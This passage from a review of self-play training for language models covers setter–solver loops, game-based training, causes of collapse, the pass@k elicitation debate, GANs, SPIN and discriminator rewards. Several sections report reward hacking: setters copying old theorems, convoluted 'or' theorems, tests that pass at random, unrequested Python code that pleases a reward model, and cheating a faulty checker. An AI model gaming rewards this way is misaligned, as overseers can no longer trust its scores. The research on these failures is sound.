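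The method still needs a good deal of human work. People wrote the projects and packaged each one with the other software it depends on. Wei and colleagues stress that the model receives no information about existing tests, but their checks accept only test files that were already in the project, so a project without tests would produce no valid bugs. The method also worked best with detailed instructions to remove substantial code or undo historical changes. A plain request to plant a bug led to trivial one-line changes and the weakest results.

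### How much does the setter's reward matter?

Training the setter often adds less than the attention paid to its rewards might suggest. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the setter to follow its instructions, the general model's average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Hiding earlier tasks from the setter lowered it more, to 43.8, probably because the new tasks became less varied. Wei and colleagues rewarded the setter for any valid bug, whatever its difficulty, and found almost no difference. They suggest that one success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to teach the setter much. R-Zero gained more from training its setter, which raised the mathematics average from 45.0 to 49.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model but only from 52.1 to 53.7 for the 8-billion one.

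Another possible reason is that difficulty is a poor guide to what a task teaches. A puzzle about obscure text formatting and a problem in algebra may have the same success rate, but only the algebra will help with a mathematics test. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the setter for tasks that push the solver in a useful direction. Its measure is based on gradients. The gradient of a model's error on a problem shows how each weight affects that error, and so how to change the weights to reduce it. The method computes one gradient for the new task with a verified solution, and another for a small reference set of 32 human-written mathematics problems. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

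r = (g_task · g_ref) ÷ (‖g_task‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction. A value of 0 means a small step of training on the task would barely change the model's performance on the reference problems, and a negative value means it would make the model worse at them.

The comparison again used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Absolute Zero's coding tasks, with three runs for each reward. The new reward raised average accuracy from 56.9 to 58.4 per cent on coding and from 47.7 to 50.4 on mathematics. The mathematics gain is uncertain because the three runs' scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0 on mathematics, so Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty seems to have added nothing there, though it did help with coding.

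A second experiment shows how a setter can exploit even this reward. The setter proposed theorems for a solver that wrote proofs in Lean, starting each time from a theorem the solver had already proved. The reward compared the new proof's gradient with the old one's, so the easiest way to score well was to repeat the old theorem. After 75 rounds, 96 per cent of the eligible proposals were near copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The solver then proved as many theorems as it did when the setter was rewarded for difficulty, with 40 per cent less computing time.

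Lean had confirmed that each copied theorem was true, but it had no way to measure whether proving the theorem again was useful. Wei and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility in their own setup, where a setter that controls the tests could write one that passes at random a quarter of the time. The setter would then earn close to the maximum reward, and the solver would learn nothing.

### Learning to reason from simple games

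Games come with ready-made tasks and an exact way to score them, so nobody has to set problems for the model. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three two-player, text-based games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with a three-card deck. They wanted to see whether practice at games would improve the models' reasoning on other tasks.

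One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1. Some roles have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the scores for each role in each game and subtract it from the result. If the first player has been averaging 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier side. Without this correction, models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

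Liu and colleagues then gave the models six mathematics tests and two tests of science and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. The same model reached only 39.7 when it was trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a much larger model. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised its score to 43.4. A larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, rose from 39.5 to 49.6, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2 points. Liu and colleagues found habits in the games that also appeared in the models' mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. They looked for these patterns afterwards, so the examples make it plausible that the habits caused the improvement but don't prove it.

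Yuan et al. also found transfer in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on competitive and cooperative games, then placed it in systems where several models work together. Scores rose by up to 10 per cent on AIME problems, but by only 3.5 per cent on average across all the reasoning tests.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) use separate programs for the self-play, which learn board games much as AlphaZero did. At each move, the program searches ahead and records the move it chose, an alternative and the likely consequences. Each recorded line of play is checked for legality against the game's rules, and software turns the record into a written explanation for a language model to learn from. Training on these explanations raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6 per cent, and its win rate at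 games it had not practised from 15 to 45 per cent. The supervision can be better than anything the language model could have written for itself, because it comes from a stronger player.

### When the model's own opinion is part of the reward

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* applies the setter and solver game to ordinary requests, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. No rule can decide whether a reply to such a request is helpful, so a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer scores the solver's replies. The setter gets a higher reward when those scores are low.

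In some early runs, this purely competitive game degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, even when no one had asked for it. The fix was to have a frozen copy of the starting model rate each exchange from 0 to 7, with points for a clear request and a useful, well-written reply, and to add that rating to both players' rewards. This rewarded the setter for sensible requests and meant the game was no longer zero-sum.

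GPT-4o judged the trained model's replies better than the starting model's in 40.6 per cent of comparisons. Because ties counted separately, a model compared with itself would win a third of the time. Reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing dataset of requests, gave almost the same result, 40.9 per cent, and adding self-play afterwards raised it to 43.1. But replies to one group of typical chatbot questions got worse. Models judged all the replies in both training and testing, so this experiment provides weaker evidence of real improvement than tests with known answers.

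### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that the self-play stage uses no human-written problems or answers. People still supply other things, which vary by method.

| Method | Main starting models | What people supplied for self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B, general and Coder versions | The Python interpreter, three kinds of task and one trivial example |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base and 8B-Base | Instructions to write competition-style mathematics questions |
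| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base and 8B-Base | Three games and their rules |
| Language Self-Play | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | A trained reward model and a scoring guide |

The largest omission is pretraining. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but every model in the table had already learned from a huge amount of human text. A language model with random weights would write programs that didn't run and get every answer wrong, so neither role would earn a useful reward. The pretraining text also contains many human-written problems and solutions, which the setter can imitate and vary.

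How much a model gains seems to depend heavily on what it has already learned. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-7B-Coder but only 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B, which gained more (4.5 points) from training on human-written mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B-Base made large gains from mathematics problems it set itself, from poker and from the records of board-game programs. Since poker doesn't teach geometry, it seems more likely that these kinds of practice all helped the model use mathematics it had already absorbed, as in the "elicitation" view that Lambert describes. Liu and colleagues have some evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because their games also improved a model that had already been trained extensively in reasoning. But average test scores can't settle the question, since they rise both when a model learns something new and when it uses old knowledge more reliably.

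Many recent methods use more outside data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the setter a few human-written examples, and trains the solver on a mix of human-written and self-generated problems of medium difficulty. It contrasts this with SPICE, whose setter bases its questions and answers on passages from a large collection of documents.

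Other work has extended the use of exact checkers. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) points out that R-Zero has to try every candidate question on the solver before discarding the unsuitable ones, which takes 80,000 answers a round (ten attempts at each of 8,000 questions). In the paper's own version, the setter writes tasks in ordinary language and a program checks the solutions. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) covers problems that ask for the best choice under a set of constraints. The solver reads a description in words, then produces a mathematical model of the problem and a program that solves it. Separate checks score the model and the program, so getting only one right does not earn full marks.

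*Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies the approach to long tasks in which each action changes the environment, where writing problems by hand is especially laborious. It cites one earlier project that took five months of human effort to generate data. Its setter explores the environment, then writes a task along with checks on the state that a successful solver should leave behind. People don't have to write the checks, but a badly written check could reward a solver that hasn't done the task.

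## Why does self-play stall or collapse, and has it gone beyond human work?

Models that set themselves problems often improve for a few rounds and then stop, as R-Zero did, or end up worse than they began. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by separately varying the rule that decides which of these problems enter training and the reward for solving them.

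### A filter on the tasks

The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base as both setter and solver. As in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, the setter wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicted the output. A filter like Absolute Zero's admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. This excludes, for example, a program that prints the members of a set in whatever order the computer stores them, because that task has no single right answer. When the filter was off, any task in the right format entered training.

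The solver's reward came in two versions. The first was 1 if the solver's answer matched Python's output and 0 otherwise. The second did not use Python. Instead, the solver answered each question 16 times, and each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 answers that were identical to it.

Suppose the program prints 7 but all sixteen answers are 9. Every answer is wrong, yet each earns the full reward of 16/16. The reward can favour a mistake well before it becomes unanimous. If twelve answers are 9 and four are 7, each 9 earns 0.75 and each 7 earns 0.25. The right answers then have an advantage of about −1.73 and the wrong ones about +0.58, so the update makes the mistake more likely. Once all sixteen agree, every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the model back towards 7.

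The setter's reward was the share of the solver's attempts that failed. Pu and colleagues measured failure against either the true output or the output the setter had claimed. They tried seven combinations, first in Python and then in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers.

| Setter's tasks scored against | Solver's reward | Filter | Final accuracy, Python | Final accuracy, small language |
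|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Self-agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Setter's claim | Self-agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Setter's claim | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Setter's claim | Self-agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

The untrained model scored about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the small language. With the filter on, the model learned under every combination of rewards, even the one in which neither role's reward used the true output. Without the filter, every Python run ended below 1 per cent.

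The Python runs failed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for self-agreement settled on the same wrong answers within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for matching Python's output failed because the training pool filled with programs whose output varied between executions, so a sensible prediction could still score 0.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is sufficient for stability and that no reward they tested is sufficient without it. The second claim is too broad. In the small language, where every valid expression has exactly one answer, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy without the filter, so they learned little but did not collapse. Pu and colleagues reply that the language already provided what the filter provides. That seems right, but it means that stability requires each task to have a definite answer, and a filter is only one way to ensure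 this.

The filter also has to be strict. In a further set of Python runs, with self-agreement as the solver's reward, the filter let through a fixed percentage of the tasks it should have rejected. At 5 per cent leakage, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test questions barely changed, falling from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 per cent at 20 per cent leakage but fell to 0.4 per cent at 40. A broader average over several kinds of test dropped below its starting level only at 70 per cent leakage, so that average alone would not have revealed the collapse at 40.

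In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for a run that stayed strict. This is puzzling, because the same leak from the start had done almost no harm. Results may vary a lot from run to run.

Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". With the filter off and self-agreement as the solver's reward, Python training collapsed sooner when the setter's reward used the true output than when it used the setter's own claims. They attribute this to the better-informed setter writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's sixteen answers converge more quickly, whether or not they are right. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in how fast they collapsed. The effect may not be general, because in the small language the run with the better-informed setter finished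 with the higher accuracy, 38 per cent against 18.

A strict filter prevented collapse but not stagnation. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the setter's proposals were both valid and suitably difficult. The solver kept learning from stored tasks for a while, then stopped improving.

### Setters that drift towards useless theorems

A task can pass a validity filter and still not be worth practising. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this problem in mathematics by running a self-play loop for much longer than earlier work had. They tested how many of 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, a system could eventually solve.

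The Self-Guided Self-Play method has a setter, a solver and a third role called the Guide. All three start as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which DeepSeek had already trained extensively to write Lean proofs. In each round, the setter writes a simpler, related theorem for every problem not yet solved. The solver attempts each original problem and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.

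Without the Guide, the setter's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, and its theorems grew steadily more convoluted, with conclusions that became long strings of alternatives joined by "or". More than 80 per cent of the theorems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the original problems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of them, which gave it more training material than before, but the extra practice did not help it solve more of the original problems.

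The Guide discourages this by scoring each new theorem on three points:

- relevance to the unsolved problem, from 0 to 5
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4
- redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not

It combines them as

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The score can't go below 0, and it is automatically 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. The setter's reward is then

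reward = (1 − s) × Guide score

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is also 0 if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the round. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of its eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The Guide score is 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6, or 4.5. A tangled theorem with a complexity of 3 earns nothing, however well judged its difficulty. If the two parts were added together, the setter could make up for a worthless theorem by getting the difficulty right, but multiplying them rules this out.

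The Guide's standards came partly from people. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the theorems it produced, and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. The Guide does not learn during training, but they expect it would need to for the hardest problems.

To compare methods, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of problems each had solved so far and estimated where it would level off. The estimated limit was 67.1 per cent for the full method and 65.5 per cent without the Guide. These estimates vary by about 1.1 points, so the Guide's effect on the limit is small and somewhat uncertain. The full method's limit was about 7 per cent higher than that of the best version of plain reinforcement learning. Basing new theorems on particular unsolved problems mattered more than the Guide. A setter that wrote theorems without seeing those problems, and without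 the Guide, did no better than plain reinforcement learning.

Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the problems unsolved after 4 million generated attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play had solved almost 10 per cent of those after 8 million attempts. After 6.3 million, it had solved more of the full set than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four attempts at each problem (pass@4).

The comparison with the larger model is less impressive than it sounds, because four attempts at each problem total only about 13,300. The small model was also trained on the problems it was scored on, and a problem counted as solved if any proof succeeded during training. There was no test on held-out problems. The experiment therefore shows that self-play can find more proofs for a fixed list of problems, but not that the small model became better than the larger one at proving new theorems.

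The solver can cause a stall too. When it was trained with a common method called CISPO, its attempts at a given theorem quickly became nearly identical, so it solved the theorem either every time or never. The setter gets no reward in either case, and self-play reached the same limit as CISPO alone. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on successful proofs of problems it solved no more than half the time.

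Chen and Li (2026) study when such a loop can keep going in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of a given kind would succeed on them at similar rates. If the network is well enough connected, a setter that moves at random between neighbouring theorems lets the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But most of these theorems could be ever more complicated arithmetic, so Chen and Li also propose measuring the number of theorems within a few steps of something the prover can already prove.

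### Old questions in new words

Setters that write questions in ordinary language have a similar weakness in that they repeat themselves. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds instead of three. The smaller model's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 per cent after the third round to 42.9 per cent after the fifth, almost exactly the untrained model's score. GPT-4o classified 71 per cent of new questions as equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84 per cent by the end.

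R-Zero penalizes similar questions only within a batch, so its setter could reuse questions from earlier rounds without penalty. The penalty compares words, so the setter could also avoid it by rewording the same problem. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can become one about cars and their wheels with the same algebra.

Li and colleagues therefore keep a record of past questions, translate each question into a short program that would solve it, and compare the programs. With these changes, the average kept rising for all five rounds, to 52.6 per cent. Repetition fell, but GPT-4o still classified 53 per cent of the last round's questions as repeats.

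*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) identifies a similar cause but proposes a different fix. The method sorts mathematics into 128 regions and gives the setter a bonus for questions from regions it has neglected. It beat R-Zero by about 4 points on one set of competition problems. The regions come from about 12,500 existing problems, so the method still relies on outside data, as Mishra acknowledges.

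Some researchers think that better rewards for the setter can't solve the problem on their own. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note that the setter, the solver and any model that checks the answers all draw on the same weights. In the strict information-theoretic sense, rearranging what those weights contain adds no information. Self-play can still help because some computations are much easier to do than to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from the product, so a setter can easily produce a question that is hard for the solver.

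On this argument, the important quantity is learnable information, meaning patterns that a model with a given size and computing budget can pick up. Trivial tasks contain few such patterns, and impossibly hard ones look like noise. Liu and colleagues estimated the learnable information in tasks from a loop like Absolute Zero's and found that it rose and fell over the rounds instead of growing steadily. They recommend increasing the model's size or computing budget during training and having the setter search for new material from outside. The experiments are small and the measure is new. It also counts patterns that may be useless, as they acknowledge, so it can't replace tests of accuracy.

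Liu and colleagues also say in their conference slides that this kind of training is "not real self-play", because it is not a zero-sum game and has no equilibrium of the usual kind. They compare it to an automatically generated curriculum. This may help explain why it stalls where AlphaGo Zero did not, since a setter can keep earning rewards while repeating itself, whereas a Go player that does so will lose to an opponent that has learned the trick.

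Related methods that have no setter also often stall. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two mathematics models on selections of their own answers. The larger model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 per cent by the third round, after which both models gained little or got worse.

### Does training only bring out what was already there?

A more basic objection, the elicitation view, is that reinforcement learning may only draw out what a language model could already do. Most of the evidence comes from training on human-written problems, but self-play updates the solver in the same way, so the objection would apply to it too.

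The usual test is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts (its pass@1), the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds (its pass@256) is about 92 per cent. Measuring pass@k with a large k can therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

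Suppose an untrained model, called the base model, solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt or a few, but solved fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

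Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions written by its trained version, which suggests it could have produced them itself. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given.

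Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute what this means. Training typically uses eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it no longer solves some other problems. In one of their runs, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

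A fall in the total can therefore hide real gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although a larger number that it had solved became unsolved. They then trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Because there were no right answers to reinforce, the training can only have worked by making the failed answers less likely. This result is the strongest of the replies because the improvement did not come from a better model's solutions.

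Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models. But before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. It fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can add something new.

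Other studies suggest that the losses depend on the problems and the model. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), they fall mainly on borderline problems, which the base model solves only occasionally. Training may lock the model into a wrong approach before it happens to find a right answer. Coverage can also rise. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and found that the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They still interpret this as better use of existing knowledge, because the model's internal states did not become better at distinguishing sound reasoning from mistakes.

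The dispute may overstate the difference between using existing knowledge better and gaining new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points to how errors multiply in long solutions. If a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole proof about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the proof more than a third of the time. It can then prove something that was out of reach in practice, without having learned any new kind of step.

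The same reasoning applies to Go, where a program that moves at random has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game but does not know how to play. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and answer that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, between 128 and about 1,000. That makes their evidence a fair description of the training methods they tested, but it does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. They suggest that better exploration or longer training might overcome the limits they observed.

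How much pass@k matters in practice also depends on whether anything can pick out the right attempt. Lean can find the one valid proof among 256, so a mathematician with a base model and plenty of computing power might do without some of the training. Someone asking for medical advice has no such checker, so they depend on the improvement in the first answer. Even with Lean, though, Bailey and colleagues' self-play solved more problems than repeated sampling without training did.

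### What has gone beyond human work?

Systems trained by self-play have surpassed the best human players at Go. The experiments with language models described so far do not show anything comparable, because their mathematics and coding tests used problems that people had already solved.

AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton offer as their main success, comes closer. For a hard target problem, a language model writes variants, such as special cases or simpler versions, and the prover trains on them before returning to the target. The prover learns nothing from a target if every attempt fails, but by solving a variant it may learn a technique that it needs for the target.

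AlphaProof is only partly an example of self-play. Its setter, the model that writes the problem variants, is a fixed version of Google's Gemini and does not improve along with the prover, according to Bailey and colleagues. When they froze the setter in their own system, the system still beat plain reinforcement learning, but it solved fewer problems than with a setter that kept learning, because the solver soon mastered everything the frozen setter tended to write. AlphaProof achieved its medal-standard result in a contest for school students, with problems that have known solutions, and it did not surpass professional mathematicians.

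Chen and Li mention language models reported to assist with open research problems in mathematics, and others that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A new result on an open problem, even one that people contributed to, goes beyond earlier human work in a way that a contest score does not. But such a result does not by itself show that self-play helped produce it. Chen and Li call self-play a promising technique for training theorem provers, but they do not credit it with either achievement.

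To credit self-play for a proof, we would need evidence about how the system was trained, such as whether it practised on problems it had set itself. The proof can't provide this, because Lean checks it the same way however the prover learned to write it.

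## What can a generator learn from a trained discriminator?

Lean can check only proofs written in Lean, and no program can check whether a story is good or a proof in ordinary prose is sound. A trained discriminator can substitute for a checker, but what the generator learns depends on what the discriminator detects. Some discriminators distinguish human work from machine work, and others right answers from wrong ones.

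### Real or fake

The generative adversarial network comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns random noise z into an image G(z). The discriminator D looks at an image x and estimates the probability, D(x), that it came from the real data. Both networks act on one quantity:

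V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

The discriminator is trained to maximize V by giving real images probabilities near 1 and fakes probabilities near 0. The generator is trained to minimize V by producing fakes that the discriminator classifies as real.

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) ÷ (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

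where p_data(x) is the probability of the image in the real data and p_g(x) is its probability in the generator's output. Suppose 30 per cent of the real pictures show cats but only 10 per cent of the generated ones do. If a discriminator knows only that a picture shows a cat, its best estimate is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. Cats look real to it, so the generator gains by making more of them. If the generator overshoots to 50 per cent, the estimate drops to 0.375 and it gains by making fewer. The pressure disappears at 30 per cent, where the estimate is 0.5.

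Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the game has one optimum, at which the generator's output has exactly the same distribution as the data and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every sample. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function and that the discriminator is retrained to its optimum after each change in the generator. In practice, a generator that trains too long against a discriminator that isn't updated may keep producing the same few images.

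Even a perfectly trained generator would only reproduce the data distribution. An image better than anything in the data has zero probability under that distribution, p_data, so the ideal discriminator assigns it a 100% probability of being fake. AlphaGo's Move 37 earned its reward by helping to win the game, but a discriminator trained on professional games would have scored it lower because it was unusual.

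### A language model against its earlier self

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied a similar game, called SPIN, to language models in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts with a model already trained to imitate a set of reference answers. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts, and a new version learns to prefer the reference answers over the current model's answers. The new version then becomes the opponent for the next round.

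SPIN needs no separate discriminator, because the change in the model's own probabilities does the job. If y is the reference answer and y′ is the old model's answer, the loss is the average of

log(1 + e^(−t)), where t = λ log(p_new(y) ÷ p_old(y)) − λ log(p_new(y′) ÷ p_old(y′))

and λ is a constant that controls how far each round moves the model. At the start of a round, the new and old models are identical, so t is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Take λ = 1, and suppose the new model doubles the probability of the reference answer and halves that of its predecessor's answer. Then t is log 4 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

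Chen and colleagues prove that training stops when the model matches the data. At that point y and y′ come from the same distribution, so t averages zero for any new model. Because the loss curve is convex (it bends upwards), values of t scattered around zero give a higher average loss than a t of exactly zero. The loss is therefore lowest when the new model is the same as the old one. Conversely, if some setting of the model's weights can match the data, then with a suitable λ training will not stop until the model matches it.

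They also derive what an ideal round produces:

p_new is proportional to p_old × (p_data ÷ p_old)^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, the model would go straight to the data distribution. An answer that never occurs in the data ends up with zero probability, however good it is, for any value of λ.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts from a set of conversations on which it had already trained. Its average over six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points and the second 1.3, and later gains shrank towards zero. Further training by plain imitation of the conversations added less than a point, so SPIN got more out of the same data. In one example that suggests how, the original model made up exact percentages when asked how people in Southampton commute, while the reference answer included a disclaimer about lacking current figures. After one round,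 the model gave a general description without numbers.

The reference answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, rather than from people. A model that fully matched them would therefore behave like another company's chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling", and suggest that a target which changes during training might get past it. If the fixed target is human writing, the ceiling is human performance, and a model that reached it would make the writers' mistakes as often as they did.

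### Learning from experts without a checker

A generator limited to human level can still perform well, because if every reference answer is right, a generator that matches them will always be right too. Several groups have therefore tried to teach reasoning by rewarding a model for answers that a discriminator cannot distinguish from an expert's. The reference answers don't include reasoning, so the generator has to develop its own reasoning to reach them.

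In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one model as both generator and critic. The generator answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly, the generator earns 1 when the critic picks the wrong answer, and each gets a smaller reward for a tie. With a tie reward of 0.55, one of the values they tested, the critic does best to choose only when its chance of being right is above 55 per cent. Without ties, the critic would have to guess when the generator was as good as the expert, making the rewards noisy.

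| Task and model size | Imitating the expert answers | Reward from the critic | Reward from an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24 (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% correct | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics (7 billion) | 42.3% correct | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry (7 billion) | 5.9% wins against expert poems | 25.0% | Not available |

The critic provided most of the benefit of an exact checker on the number puzzle, but less of it on general mathematics. It had evidently learned something about correctness, since using it to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers from the smallest model raised accuracy in mathematics from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent. The critic also had to be trained on earlier answers, much as AlphaStar's agents had to play past opponents. Without a store of these answers, the smallest model scored 35.4 per cent, about the same as plain imitation.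 In poetry, where GPT-5 chose the winners, a generator that matched the experts would win about half the time.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) closed the remaining gap on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing arithmetic expressions in code, and working out a molecule's formula from its description in a standard notation. The judge is a separate model, which can be larger than the generator, and it receives only the final answer. The generator's reward is the judge's estimated probability that the answer is a reference.

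Such a judge might at first tell real answers from generated ones by their length or formatting. Once the generator has copied those, the judge has to use a deeper difference. For example, it can easily reject an answer to 1,234 × 5,678 that ends in 7, because 4 × 8 ends in 2, but it needs a better test once the generator gets the last digits right. Eventually, the only remaining difference is that some of the generated answers are wrong. Bou and colleagues found that larger judges and longer training helped. In the coding task, a generator trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge outperformed the version trained with an exact checker after 4,000 steps. They trained their own method for longer than the comparison versions, so the result shows that a learned reward can catch up with a checker, but not that it is more efficient.

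They then used the method to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the titles. Human scientists found these abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts by leading general-purpose models. But many different abstracts could fit one title, whereas in multiplication only the right answer matches the reference. The generator learned what funded proposals look like, and an abstract can look genuine without describing research that would work.

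Code falls between these cases. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix bugs, using fixes written by human programmers as references. A discriminator on its own taught the generator to make small, human-looking changes but did not make the fixes work more often. Damani and colleagues suggest that anyone can see the size of a change in the examples, while correctness is only implicit. Their main method multiplies the two signals:

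reward = (1 if the fix passes the tests, otherwise 0) × the discriminator's probability that the fix is human

A working fix that the discriminator rates 70 per cent likely to be human-written earns a reward of 0.7, while a broken fix earns nothing, however human it looks. Training with this reward raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, close to the result of training on the tests alone. The model's changes stayed small, whereas the model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs.

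The discriminator also helped when the tests were faulty. On a number puzzle with a checker that the model could cheat, training on the checker alone taught the model to cheat. The combined reward raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent with very little cheating, because the human examples contained no cheating and the discriminator could detect solutions that did.

All three discriminators learn to identify where an answer came from, so they belong in the same category as SPIN. They can teach a generator correctness when the references are reliably correct and style doesn't reveal the source. None of them is trained to prefer an answer that is better than the references, so in Damani and colleagues' method any improvement on human accuracy has to come from the tests.

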